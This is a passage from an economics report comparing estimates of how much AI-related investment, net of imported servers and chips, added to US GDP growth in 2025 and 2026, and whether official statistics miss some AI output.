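Inventories cause the same problem from one quarter to the next. Carpinelli and colleagues report that imports of computers and peripherals grew at rates of 236, 47 and 24 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, while business investment in them grew at 104, 62 and 46 percent. Imports grew faster than investment in the first quarter and more slowly in the next two, which is consistent with distributors and data center builders stocking up before the tariffs and installing the machines later. If so, subtracting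 imports in the quarter they arrive makes AI's contribution look too small at first and too large afterwards. Most of this evens out over a full year, so it cannot explain much of the gap between zero and the higher estimates for 2025 as a whole.

The third problem is that the subtraction hides some American work and the rack example omits some. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that the data center would buy its electricity, so their $4.5 million excludes new power plants. It also excludes software, much of which American programmers write, and the cost of developing the models that run on the servers.

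The price of a finished rack from Mexico includes Nvidia's profit on chips it designs in the United States, so subtracting the full $3 million subtracts that profit too. In principle, the national accounts add it back by counting Nvidia's earnings from abroad as exports, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the official figures may not capture all of those earnings.

Selling computing to foreigners also adds to GDP. When a German company runs its software in a data center in Virginia, its payment counts as a US export. BEA's category for this, exports of computer services, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11 percent, or about $8 billion, from a year earlier. That increase was about 0.03 percent of GDP, so these exports did not change the result much in 2025.

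### Morningstar's reply

*5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, disputes the zero estimate, which it describes as perhaps the consensus "among more sophisticated observers." Morningstar estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025 as officially measured, and that the figure would be 0.6 points if BEA had fully measured investment in IT equipment. Its *US Economic Outlook* (2026) gives the same 0.4-point estimate.

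Other analysts who subtract imports also find a positive contribution for 2025. Joseph Politano, who writes the newsletter Apricitas Economics, estimates 0.2 points, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Goldman Sachs, Others, Say AI Contributed "Basically Zero" To 2025 US Economy* (2026).

Even Morningstar's 0.4 points is about 18 percent of the 2.2 percent growth that BEA was then reporting for 2025. That share is far closer to Hatzius's answer than to the 92 percent claimed for the first half of the year.

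According to Morningstar, estimates of zero contain two mistakes even if the official data are right. They leave out data center buildings and the non-computing equipment in them, as well as spending on AI services that the accounts treat as investment in intangible assets such as software.

The first omission was small in 2025, according to J.P. Morgan's construction figures. Power and cooling equipment cost more than the building, but some of it comes from Mexico. Construction matters more in 2026. Goldman's August report assumes AI-related construction grew by about $45 billion over the previous year. Before adjusting for building costs, that is about 0.14 percent of GDP, as much as the bank's whole estimate of AI's contribution to measured growth.

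Since imported servers add almost nothing and buildings added little in 2025, most of Morningstar's 0.4 points probably comes from software and AI services. The article does not give a breakdown, and it states the rule on what counts as investment too broadly. The computing that OpenAI rents to train a new model can count as investment, but a carmaker's payment for AI on its production line is an intermediate input. Goldman cites the treatment of AI spending as an intermediate input as one of its two reasons for the low figure, so the two firms disagree mainly about how much AI spending counts as investment.

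How spending on AI services is classified could change the result by more than Goldman's entire estimate. The bank expected this spending to rise by about $60 billion in 2026, or 0.19 percent of GDP. That increase would add almost 0.2 percentage points to growth, before adjusting for prices, if it were all investment, consumption or exports, but nothing directly if it were all intermediate input.

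Carpinelli and colleagues knew of no data on how computing sales are split between final users and other businesses. In January 2026 they thought it reasonable to assume that a large share went to final users, because companies outside the AI industry had only begun to adopt the technology. If they were right, AI's contribution in 2025 was small but positive.

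## Why do estimates that subtract imports still disagree?

Economists who subtract imports still disagree about how much AI contributed to growth in 2025, with estimates ranging from near zero (Goldman) to about half a percentage point. For 2026 the range is wider, from roughly zero to about 0.8 points. BEA has no AI category for investment or trade, so each economist chooses which purchases to add and which imports to subtract. Those choices differ, and the imports they subtract often do not match the purchases they add.

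### The Bank of Italy estimate

Carpinelli and colleagues start from the categories Furman used (information processing equipment and software) and subtract imports of technology goods. For the first quarter of 2025, this lowers the estimated contribution to growth from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Their net figures for the next two quarters are 0.6 and 0.2.

They put the average at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, but the numbers in their chart give a lower share. Technology contributed 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points in the three quarters, while GDP grew at rates of −0.6, 3.8 and 4.3 percent. That is 1.1 of 7.5 points, or 15 percent. Even if all three contributions were as high as rounding allows, the share would be only 17 percent. Still, 15 percent is a lot for categories that make up about 4 percent of GDP.

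### The Federal Reserve estimate

Soto and colleagues use a different list. They count software, computers and peripherals, data center construction and power facilities. They leave out communication equipment, which includes the networking gear in data centers but also mobile phones and broadcast transmitters. They calculate each category's contribution to annualized GDP growth, C, with this formula:

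C = 400 × (N₀ / Y₀) × (R₁ / R₀ − 1) + (N₁ / Y₁) × [100 × ((Q₁ / Q₀)⁴ − 1) − 400 × (Q₁ / Q₀ − 1)]

N is spending on the category in current dollars, and R is that spending adjusted for prices. Y is GDP in current dollars, and Q is real GDP. The subscript 0 marks the previous quarter and 1 the current one.

The first part multiplies the category's share of GDP by its real growth during the quarter, then by four to get an annual rate and by 100 to get percentage points. The second part is a small correction. BEA annualizes GDP growth by compounding it over four quarters, which gives slightly more than multiplying by four, and each category gets its share of the difference.

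Computers in the first quarter of 2026 are an example. At the end of 2025, businesses were buying computers and peripherals at an annual rate of $325 billion, about 1.03 percent of GDP. Soto and colleagues estimate that computers contributed 0.59 percentage points to annualized GDP growth in the next quarter, which implies that real purchases grew about 14 percent in three months (400 × 0.0103 × 0.143 ≈ 0.59). The correction for computers was less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

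For trade, they take BEA's figures for net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, meaning exports minus imports. Some of those computers go to households, and BEA does not say how many. To allow for this, Soto and colleagues scale the imports down by a weight:

w = K / (K + S)

K is total imports of capital goods, which are machines and equipment for businesses, and S is total imports of consumer goods. Both leave out cars, and S also leaves out food. If a country imports $120 billion of capital goods and $80 billion of consumer goods, w is 0.6. A rise in computer imports that would otherwise subtract 1 point from growth then subtracts 0.6 points. They scale exports the same way, using export totals.

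The Soto and colleagues data give these contributions in percentage points:

| Quarter | Software | Computers | Data centers and power | Gross | Net trade | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
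| 2026 Q1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The 0.73 points for 2026 Q1 therefore already account for the import drag of 0.45 points, so subtracting it again to get 0.28 is a mistake.

Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted the same estimate as 0.63 points of 1.6 percent growth in Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026). The 0.63 figure probably predates BEA's June revision of that quarter's growth to 2.1 percent. AI-related investment accounts for 35 to 39 percent of the quarter's growth across the two versions. If the 0.73 points were left unrevised, that share would be 29 percent of BEA's September growth figure of 2.5 percent.

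### One quarter through both methods

For the first quarter of 2025, the Bank of Italy economists found a net contribution of 0.3 points and the Federal Reserve economists found 0.5. Carpinelli and colleagues report how much each category contributed to investment growth. The table converts these figures to contributions to GDP growth using that quarter's rate of about 0.17 points per point of investment growth. Their import figure is the difference between the gross and net totals.

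| 2025 Q1, percentage points | Bank of Italy | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Computers and peripherals | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Other information processing equipment | 0.41 | not counted |
| Data center and power construction | not counted | 0.08 |
| Gross | 1.3 | 0.99 |
| Imports or net trade | about −1.0 | −0.49 |
| Net | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The two methods produce almost the same figures for software and computers. They differ on the other equipment, which adds 0.4 points to the Bank of Italy total, and on imports, where the Bank of Italy calculation subtracts twice as much.

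The other equipment includes hospital scanners and photocopiers, many of them imported. Among technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues give growth rates only for computers, peripherals and parts. If they subtract only those, their net figure counts imported scanners as American output and is too high for the first quarter.

A weight of about one-half would reduce the Bank of Italy's import figure of 1.0 points to the Federal Reserve's 0.49. Soto and colleagues call their method rough, and the weight is its weakest part. It measures how much of all imported merchandise is equipment and how much is household goods such as clothing, toys and medicines. Those proportions are a poor guide to who buys imported computers, and businesses bought nearly all the servers behind the recent surge. The weight also falls whenever Americans import more consumer goods, as they did in early 2025 to get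 ahead of the tariffs, which makes the drag from servers look smaller even if server purchases have not fallen.

The Federal Reserve estimates would be considerably lower without the weight on imports. If that weight was about one-half throughout, removing it would raise the import drag in 2026 Q1 to about 0.9 points and reduce the net contribution to about 0.3 points. The average net contribution in 2025 would fall from 0.52 points to about 0.24. These figures are rough because the weight changes every quarter and some imported computers go to households.

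The weight cannot explain all of the disagreement. For the second quarter of 2025, the Bank of Italy's net figure was 0.6 points and the Federal Reserve's was 1.01. A decline in other information processing equipment took about 0.15 points off the Bank of Italy total, and imports took off roughly another 0.2. In the Federal Reserve data, trade subtracted only 0.01, so even doubling it would make almost no difference. Soto and colleagues count exports of computers as well as imports, and they used data that BEA has since revised. Either could account for the remainder.

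### Other estimates

In August, Pantheon estimated that AI investment contributed 0.5 points to growth in the first half of 2025. In October, Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) put the contribution "net of tech imports" at about 0.3 points. Subtracting imports probably explains most of the drop, although BEA also revised its figures in between. Oliver Allen of Pantheon later attributed 0.3 points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters to AI investment, according to *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026). That is 12 percent of growth, close to the 15 percent in the Bank of Italy chart.

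According to *Signal Briefing*, Politano's estimate of 0.2 points for 2025 also subtracts imports, which Politano rarely does but justifies by treating AI as a "special case." *Signal Briefing*'s comparison also includes MRB Partners, an investment research firm, which found that AI investment contributed about 0.9 points, or roughly 40 percent of growth, before subtracting imports and 0.4 to 0.5 points afterwards.

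Knightley at ING has the highest estimate for 2026 that clearly subtracts imports. The two gross measures for the second quarter are 50.2 and 44 percent of year-on-year growth, and the share falls to 36 percent after he subtracts net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. Knightley considers this the fairest measure available and rounds it to a third of growth. GDP was growing about 2.1 percent a year according to BEA figures published by August, so 36 percent is about 0.8 percentage points.

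Chinn found almost no net contribution for most of the same period. Chinn compared investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), which covers data to the second quarter of 2026. The two looked like "a wash in an accounting sense" except in the second quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows them roughly canceling again in the third quarter, this time with only computers and software counted as investment.

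At the other end, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November 2026 that AI-related investment had contributed about 1.3 points to recent growth. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reported the figure without its categories, period or treatment of imports. If Slok meant the four quarters to 2026 Q3, when growth was about 2.1 percent on the data then available, 1.3 points would be about 62 percent of growth. That is more than ING's broadest measure before imports, so Slok probably did not subtract them. The figure may also include more than investment, since a February chart, Apollo's *The contribution to GDP growth from AI is growing* (2026), rests partly on an assumption about upper-income households' share of consumption.

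| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Treatment of imports | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q1, Q2, Q3 | Information processing equipment, software | Subtracts technology imports | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Soto and colleagues | 2025, average of four quarters | Software, computers, data centers, power facilities | Subtracts net imports of computers and parts, scaled down | 0.52 |
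| Soto and colleagues | 2026 Q1 | Same | Same | 0.73 |
| Pantheon, August 2025 | First half of 2025 | AI-related spending | Not stated | 0.5 |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics, October 2025 | First half of 2025 | AI capital spending | Subtracts technology imports | 0.3 |
| Pantheon, February 2026 | 2025 Q1–Q3 | AI-related sectors | Not stated | 0.3 |
| Politano | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracts imports | 0.2 |
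| MRB Partners | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracts real imports of computers, semiconductors and telecom equipment | 0.4–0.5 |
| Knightley, broad | Year to 2026 Q2 | Information processing equipment, software, data centers | None subtracted | about 1.1 (50.2% of growth) |
| Knightley, core | Year to 2026 Q2 | Computers, software | None subtracted | about 0.9 (44%) |
| Knightley, net | Year to 2026 Q2 | Computers, software, data centers | Subtracts net imports of computers and semiconductors | about 0.8 (36%) |
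| Chinn, in Econbrowser | 2026 Q3 | Computers, software | Subtracts all imports of computers and semiconductors, ignores exports | about 0 |
| Slok | "Recent" growth, November 2026 | AI-related investment | Not stated | 1.3 |

For 2025, the estimates that clearly subtract imports are fairly close together, at about 0.2 to 0.5 points. The larger disagreement is over 2026, where ING and Chinn get very different answers from nearly the same investment categories.

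### Which imports to subtract

Knightley and Chinn both subtract imported semiconductors, but Soto and colleagues do not. There is a good argument for subtracting them, because American factories build some imported chips into servers. If an analyst subtracts only finished computers, a server assembled in Texas from Taiwanese chips counts as entirely American. But semiconductors also go into cars, phones and washing machines, so subtracting all of them deducts too much from AI investment.

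Exports matter too, because the same chip can cross the border more than once. Suppose $2 million of Taiwanese chips arrive in Texas, travel to Mexico for assembly and come back inside a $3 million rack. US imports total $5 million and exports $2 million, so net imports are $3 million, which offsets the $3 million of investment. An analyst who subtracts imports and ignores exports calculates a contribution of minus $2 million, although the purchase left GDP unchanged.

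Chinn's result is lower than ING's partly because Chinn's method leaves out the growth in US exports of technology products. According to Knightley, these exports rose from $9 billion to $17 billion a month over two years. That is an increase of $96 billion at an annual rate, or about 0.15 percent of GDP for each of the two years. It is unclear how much of the increase consists of chips sent to Mexican assembly plants, but exports of chips made entirely in the US would still belong in GDP.

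All of these lists omit other imports, such as the cooling equipment and refined copper in Waugh's count of AI-related trade. Soto and colleagues, like Knightley, add the full cost of data center buildings without subtracting the foreign materials in them. This has little effect on their estimates for now, since data centers contributed only 0.03 points to growth in 2026 Q1 in the Federal Reserve data, but the effect will grow if construction speeds up.

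### Which prices to use

Real GDP excludes price changes, so analysts have to remove them from both investment and imports. This step was easy to overlook while computers were getting cheaper, but in the third quarter of 2026 prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026).

Prices were already affecting the estimates at the start of 2026. In dollars, business purchases of computers grew 18 percent between 2025 Q4 and 2026 Q1, from an annual rate of $325 billion to $384 billion. The 0.59-point contribution in the Federal Reserve data implies real growth of about 14 percent. Using the dollar figures instead would have given a contribution of about 0.75 points.

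The choice of price index matters more when an analyst uses different indexes for investment and imports. Suppose companies spend $100 million on imported servers one year and $120 million the next, and server prices rise 10 percent. Real investment rises about 9 percent. If the analyst adjusts imports using a chip price index that rose 20 percent, real imports do not rise. The calculation then adds about $9 million to US output, even though every server was imported.

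ING's net measure is open to this error. Knightley adjusts imports with the producer price index for electronic components and accessories, because chip prices had risen so fast, while BEA adjusts computer investment with its own computer price index. The trade deficit in computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose from $20 billion a month to more than $40 billion in two years, an increase equal to about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. Yet ING's net measure is only about 0.17 points lower than its core measure. Uneven growth over the two years and the data center construction that the net measure adds may explain part of the gap, but the price index probably explains most of it. If so, 36 percent is too high.

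Chip price indexes can also differ widely. Soto and colleagues publish two Bank of Korea indexes. Export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 28 percent between January 2025 and May 2026, while the index for semiconductors as a whole fell about 1 percent. Adjusting chip imports for price changes with the first index would give much lower real growth than using the second.

### Counting only growth above the old trend

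S&P Global counts only spending above the pre-2023 trend. None of the estimates in the table is described as using a similar baseline.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, projects the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above the line to data centers. Brandsaas and colleagues used a similar method in a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, where they checked BEA's computer investment figures against plans for individual projects. Epoch also found that spending on computers since mid-2023 has grown in step with net imports of AI chips and with Nvidia's sales to American customers, which supports attributing the excess to AI.

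The choice of baseline makes little difference for computers. Businesses bought them at an annual rate of $155 billion at the end of both 2022 and 2023, and $384 billion in 2026 Q1. The 2026 rate is $229 billion above a baseline of flat spending and about $202 billion above one that grows 5 percent a year.

Whether software added anything extra in 2025 depends on which year is treated as normal. In the Federal Reserve data, software contributed an average of 0.32 points to growth in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT came out, and 0.31 points in 2025. With 2022 as the normal year, software added nothing extra, and the net contribution in 2025 falls from 0.52 points to about 0.2. But software contributed only about 0.12 points in both 2023 and 2024. Measured against those years, its recovery in 2025 added nearly 0.2 points, and the net contribution is about 0.4.

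Neither baseline is obviously right, since nobody knows how much companies would have spent on software without AI. The San Francisco Fed found that investment grew fastest at firms optimistic about AI, which supports attributing some of the 2025 recovery to AI. But the similar contribution in 2022 is a reason not to attribute all of it to AI, as ING nearly does. Soto and colleagues warn that such baselines become less reliable over time, as developments unrelated to AI push spending away from the old trend.

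A baseline also changes what the result measures. S&P Global's estimate of half a percentage point for the second quarter of 2025 is the extra GDP built up since 2022, which averages about 0.2 points a year. Reading it as growth in 2025 alone would overstate AI's effect.

S&P Global also calculated that data centers and high-tech spending supplied 80 percent of the growth in final private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. This measure excludes trade, inventories and government. It counts all purchases by households and businesses, including imported servers, so there were no imports to subtract. The 80 percent is a share of growth in private spending, so it is not comparable to ING's 36 percent, which is a share of GDP growth.

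### Quarterly and yearly figures

In the Federal Reserve data, the net contribution fell from 1.01 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.14 in the fourth, then rose to 0.73. AI investment did not swing that much, but software purchases are uneven, and imported hardware often arrives in one quarter and goes into service in another.

Annualizing enlarges these timing differences. Suppose $10 billion of imported servers reach US ports in December and the buyers install them in January. Fourth-quarter imports are $40 billion higher at an annual rate, or about 0.13 percent of GDP, with no matching business investment. Because annualizing multiplies a quarter's change by about four, this lowers AI's net contribution by roughly 0.5 percentage points. The next quarter's figure is then too high.

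Averaging over a year removes most of this. The Federal Reserve estimate averages 0.58 percentage points over the four quarters to 2026 Q1, or about 21 percent of growth on the data available in July. ING's 36 percent covers a period that ended one quarter later. By then, the unusually strong second quarter of 2025 had dropped out of the comparison, and year-on-year growth had slowed from about 2.7 to about 2.1 percent. That slowdown alone would have raised the share from 21 to 27 percent if the contribution had stayed at 0.58 points.

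The estimates also use different units. Chinn's calculation for 2026 Q3 uses quarterly growth without annualizing it, so each contribution is about a quarter of the size it would be in BEA's headline figures. Each has to be multiplied by about four before it can be compared with the Federal Reserve's 0.73 points.

Estimates for the third quarter of 2026 have all of these problems. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off the quarter's annualized growth, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). The newspaper concluded that AI investment was so far holding back the US economy. That conclusion counts the machines only as imports and leaves out the investment recorded when American companies buy them. Chinn's comparison includes both, and the result is near zero.

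Even an estimate of zero may be too low for that quarter. Kommersant linked the surge in imports to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products, including the ingots and wafers used to make chips, due to take effect on December 4. Semiconductors, computers, components and telecom equipment made up 28 percent of all US imports in the quarter. If companies were stocking up again, some of that hardware was still in warehouses at the end of September and will count as business investment only once they install it.

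## Do official statistics miss part of what AI produces?

Official statistics probably miss some of what AI produces. Goldman Sachs and Morningstar disagree about AI's contribution to measured growth, but both think the official figures leave out about 0.2 percentage points. Other economists suspect a much larger gap, because AI's quality has risen and its price has fallen faster than official price indexes show.

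### How the accounts classify AI services

BEA records AI services under headings that depend on who buys them and why. Carpinelli and colleagues give these examples:

| Transaction | Category | Adds directly to GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer pays for a ChatGPT subscription | Consumer spending | Yes |
| OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud | Investment in research and development | Yes |
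| The Defense Department runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | Government spending | Yes |
| A foreign firm uses Google's cloud in a US data center | Exports | Yes |
| A company buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff | Intermediate input | No |

Most business use of AI belongs in the last row and enters GDP through what the business sells. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, by BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. BEA records $100 of investment, of which $25 is the AI provider's value added and $75 is the software company's.

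GDP can miss the benefit of an AI tool. If a software company pays $25 for a code generator to help write a program it would have sold for $100 anyway, GDP is $100 with or without the code generator. The purchase only moves $25 of value added from the software company to the company that sells the code generator. GDP rises if the programmers use the time they save to produce something else.

BEA also counts software that companies make for themselves. In another example from the BEA economists, a phone company spends $50 on AI research and uses the results to build a $50 customer service program. BEA records $100 of investment, even though nobody outside the company buys anything.

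Whether statisticians count computing services as final or intermediate purchases will matter more as the new data centers fill up. The server rack that Carpinelli and colleagues priced at about $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at the large cloud companies' listed prices, and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. If consumers, governments or foreigners rent it, nearly all of that income adds to GDP. If an American bank rents it, GDP rises only by as much as the bank's own output does.

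### Where output could go missing

Official statistics may miss some investment in AI chips. BEA treats chips as components, which count toward GDP when someone buys the finished product, such as a laptop. This method may fail when a data center owner buys chips directly and has them built into its own servers, because nobody then sells a finished computer that BEA could record as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that some servers are counted as intermediate inputs as a result. They add that companies often buy servers under confidential long-term contracts, which makes the purchases hard to separate from other technology imports.

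If BEA subtracts a $3 million server as an import but does not record the matching investment, measured GDP falls by $3 million even though American production has not changed.

Official statistics may also miss some of the profits of US chip designers, which should count as exports. Suppose $1 million of the $3 million price of a server rack from Mexico is Nvidia's return on design work done in California. If the export data include only $400,000 of that return, measured GDP is $600,000 too low. The recorded amount depends partly on the prices that multinationals set for transactions between their own subsidiaries.

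The evidence that official statistics miss AI output is weaker for models and software that companies build for themselves. *Counting AI*, a Brookings article, argues that the national accounts treat most spending on models, data sets and prompt libraries as ordinary costs. Company accounts often do, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the national accounts, counts in-house software and research as investment. It mainly leaves out the cost of retraining staff and reorganizing work around AI. BEA also depends on surveys to find the research. The National Science Foundation first asked companies about AI research in 2019, when 2,590 reported some, and has not asked consistently since.

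Renting computing makes AI investment harder to track. Coyle (2024) notes that cloud services have shifted an unknown amount of business spending from investment to intermediate inputs. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, find that this mostly changes which industry appears to own and use the capital. Total GDP stays about the same because the cloud company's server purchases already count as investment. But when a company rents computing to build something lasting, such as its own version of a model, GDP omits that investment if the company books the rental as a running cost and BEA does not reclassify it.

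Free services are also largely absent from consumer spending. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures showing that about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users, or about 4 percent, were paying subscribers in May 2025. Statisticians could value free use at what it costs to provide, at the price of a paid subscription, or at the payment people would accept to give it up. The last method would measure the benefit to users, which GDP is not designed to measure. Search engines and social media have raised the same problem for two decades.

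### Goldman's "true GDP"

The best-known estimate of the missing output comes from Goldman economists Elsie Peng, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong. In September 2025, they estimated that AI had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion (about 0.7 percent) since 2022, while the official figures included only $45 billion (about 0.2 percent) of that (Lichtenberg 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*). Those amounts equal about 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

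They found that US firms' spending on AI infrastructure had risen by $400 billion since 2022. To estimate how much of it reflected American production, they started with the revenue of companies in the AI business and removed three things:

- price increases
- foreign sales of equipment made abroad
- imported inputs

The $115 billion gap between the two figures comes largely from how BEA treats chips, which Goldman thinks should count when a company installs them in a data center. Goldman's method probably also credits the United States with the profit that American chip designers earn on chips made in Taiwan and sold to American buyers, which is reasonable because the design work happens in the United States. But company reports do not show where each dollar of value was created, so the $160 billion is a rough figure. It is probably in the 2017 prices that BEA uses for real GDP, because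 at current prices it would be only about 0.5 percent of the economy.

The roughly $160 billion in Goldman's August 2026 report is a different figure, for AI's contribution within the official statistics.

### Counting by industry

Carpinelli and colleagues also looked for AI output by totaling value added in three industries that produce it: computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and internet publishing, and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.48 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.69 in the second, more than the 0.3 and 0.6 points the same economists found for technology investment after subtracting imports. Computer systems design, which grew at an annualized rate of 23.4 percent in the second quarter, contributed 0.38 points of that quarter's total.

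The industry count is higher partly because it includes what existing data centers and programmers sell, while the investment count covers only new equipment and software. When a consumer subscribes to a chatbot that runs in a data center built in 2023, the payment counts toward value added but not investment.

The count also includes sales to other businesses. When a hospital pays a systems designer to install an AI scheduling tool, the designer's value added rises. The hospital's value added falls by the same amount unless it produces more or saves money elsewhere, but the count doesn't include that fall because the hospital is in a different industry. The three industries also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, such as setting up payroll systems, so the count overstates AI's part in growth. On the other hand, it leaves out data center construction.

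Both methods divide the same official figure but assign different parts of it to technology, so the higher total is not evidence of missing GDP.

### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, go further and treat AI as an economy of its own. They imagine that every AI data center and research lab in the United States stands on an island that buys electricity, labor and equipment from the mainland. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it brings in. They calculate it in five steps:

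1. They estimate how much electricity US data centers use for AI, and work out from the power needs of each type of chip how many hours the chips ran.
2. They multiply those hours by the rental price of each chip. This puts the value of AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
3. They assume that companies use half of the computing to train and develop models and half to run them for users.
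4. They count the training half as investment in models. They multiply the other half by 1.5 to estimate sales of AI services, since companies charge more for the services than the computing costs.
5. They subtract the cost of electricity and staff.

| $ billion, rounded | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and developing models | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
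| Electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Staff | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

Chips and buildings do not appear in the table because the island imports and installs them, so the two entries cancel.

Several of Korinek and McKelvey's inputs are guesses. They rely on anecdotal reports for the equal split of computing between training and running models, though the total is not very sensitive to it. If two-thirds of the computing went to running models, AI GDP in 2025 would be about $265 billion. The markup matters somewhat more, and at 1.2 instead of 1.5, the total would be about $218 billion.

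Official statistics already include most of the $250 billion (about 0.8 percent of US GDP), spread over cloud computing, software and research. The main exception is free use, which the method includes because it starts from electricity and chips instead of sales.

### Growth of more than 2,000 percent a year

AI GDP grew about 145 percent a year in dollars. Adjusting for quality gives the far larger growth rate. For AI services, Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the price per token at a given level of performance fell about 97 percent a year. But answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of a comparable answer fell by less, about 94 percent a year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI output as a year earlier.

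Spending on running models grew about 2.4-fold in 2025. Multiplying that by an adjustment factor of 16 gives a 39-fold rise in output. The adjustment for training is smaller, since the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability fell by about two-thirds a year. Combining the two, Korinek and McKelvey find that AI production grew by about 2,300 percent in both 2024 and 2025. AI GDP grew faster, by about 2,600 percent, because electricity and labor inputs rose more slowly than output.

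Taken literally, these rates imply that AI GDP reached $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices in 2025, about as much as the entire US economy.

A fall in the price of AI makes buyers richer only by what they save, plus the value of any extra use that becomes worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer uses two cents' worth of AI to draft a letter, and a year later the same draft costs about a tenth of a cent. Measured output per dollar has risen 16-fold, but the lawyer has saved less than two cents, and the letter is worth the same as before. If the lawyer now asks for 16 drafts, most of the extra ones are worth very little.

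The adjustment also relies on test scores, and a model that scores higher is not always more useful at work. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this, and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They think official GDP still tracks people's economic welfare reasonably well, and that AI has so far changed that welfare only modestly.

They calculate an upper limit but do not claim that growth reached it. If all the quality gains had passed directly into final goods and services, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which would put 2025 growth at about 6 percent instead of 2.

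### How much the price index matters

Bontadini and colleagues find that prices fell much more slowly. They recorded the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and left out two outliers. The average of input and output token prices fell about 24.5 percent a year. When they divided each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, the decline was 38.5 percent a year. Because that estimate uses only 19 models, its margin of error is wide, from about 14 to 56 percent.

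Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price of a fixed level of performance, which falls quickly once small models match older large ones. Bontadini and colleagues track what buyers pay for the newest models, which falls more slowly. Many businesses want the newest models, so the slower decline may be closer to what they experience.

The estimated growth in AI output depends heavily on the price index. If prices fall 38.5 percent a year, a dollar buys about 1.6 times as much as it did the year before, and the output of AI services would have grown about 290 percent in 2025. With Korinek and McKelvey's index, the estimate is more than 3,700 percent.

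The same two indexes give a rough idea of how much growth could be missed because of official price indexes. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that companies worldwide earned $72 billion from AI software and services in 2025, equal to about 0.23 percent of US GDP. Suppose that all of this revenue was American and came from final buyers, and that official price indexes showed no decline. With the 38.5 percent decline, BEA would have missed about 0.15 percentage points of growth (0.23 × 0.63). With the 94 percent decline, it would have missed about 3.5 points (0.23 × 15). The 0.15-point figure is a ceiling for the first index, since much of the revenue came from foreigners or from businesses that used the services as intermediate inputs.

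Errors in server prices matter less for GDP because most servers are imported. If BEA overstates their price, it understates real investment and real imports by about the same amount, and the two errors largely cancel.

Official price indexes have lagged new technology before. According to Korinek and McKelvey, the economist Jerry Hausman found in 1999 that the US price index for telephone service had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include cell phones. BEA has made some improvements since then, such as using quality-adjusted prices for cloud computing from a private data company starting in 2023.

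### Is the gap big enough to change the growth picture?

Economists had a similar argument about the internet when productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s. Some attributed the slowdown to statistics that missed the value of free digital services. Reviews by David Byrne and colleagues in 2016 and by Chad Syverson in 2017 found that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. Countries that used the new technology more also did not have consistently larger slowdowns.

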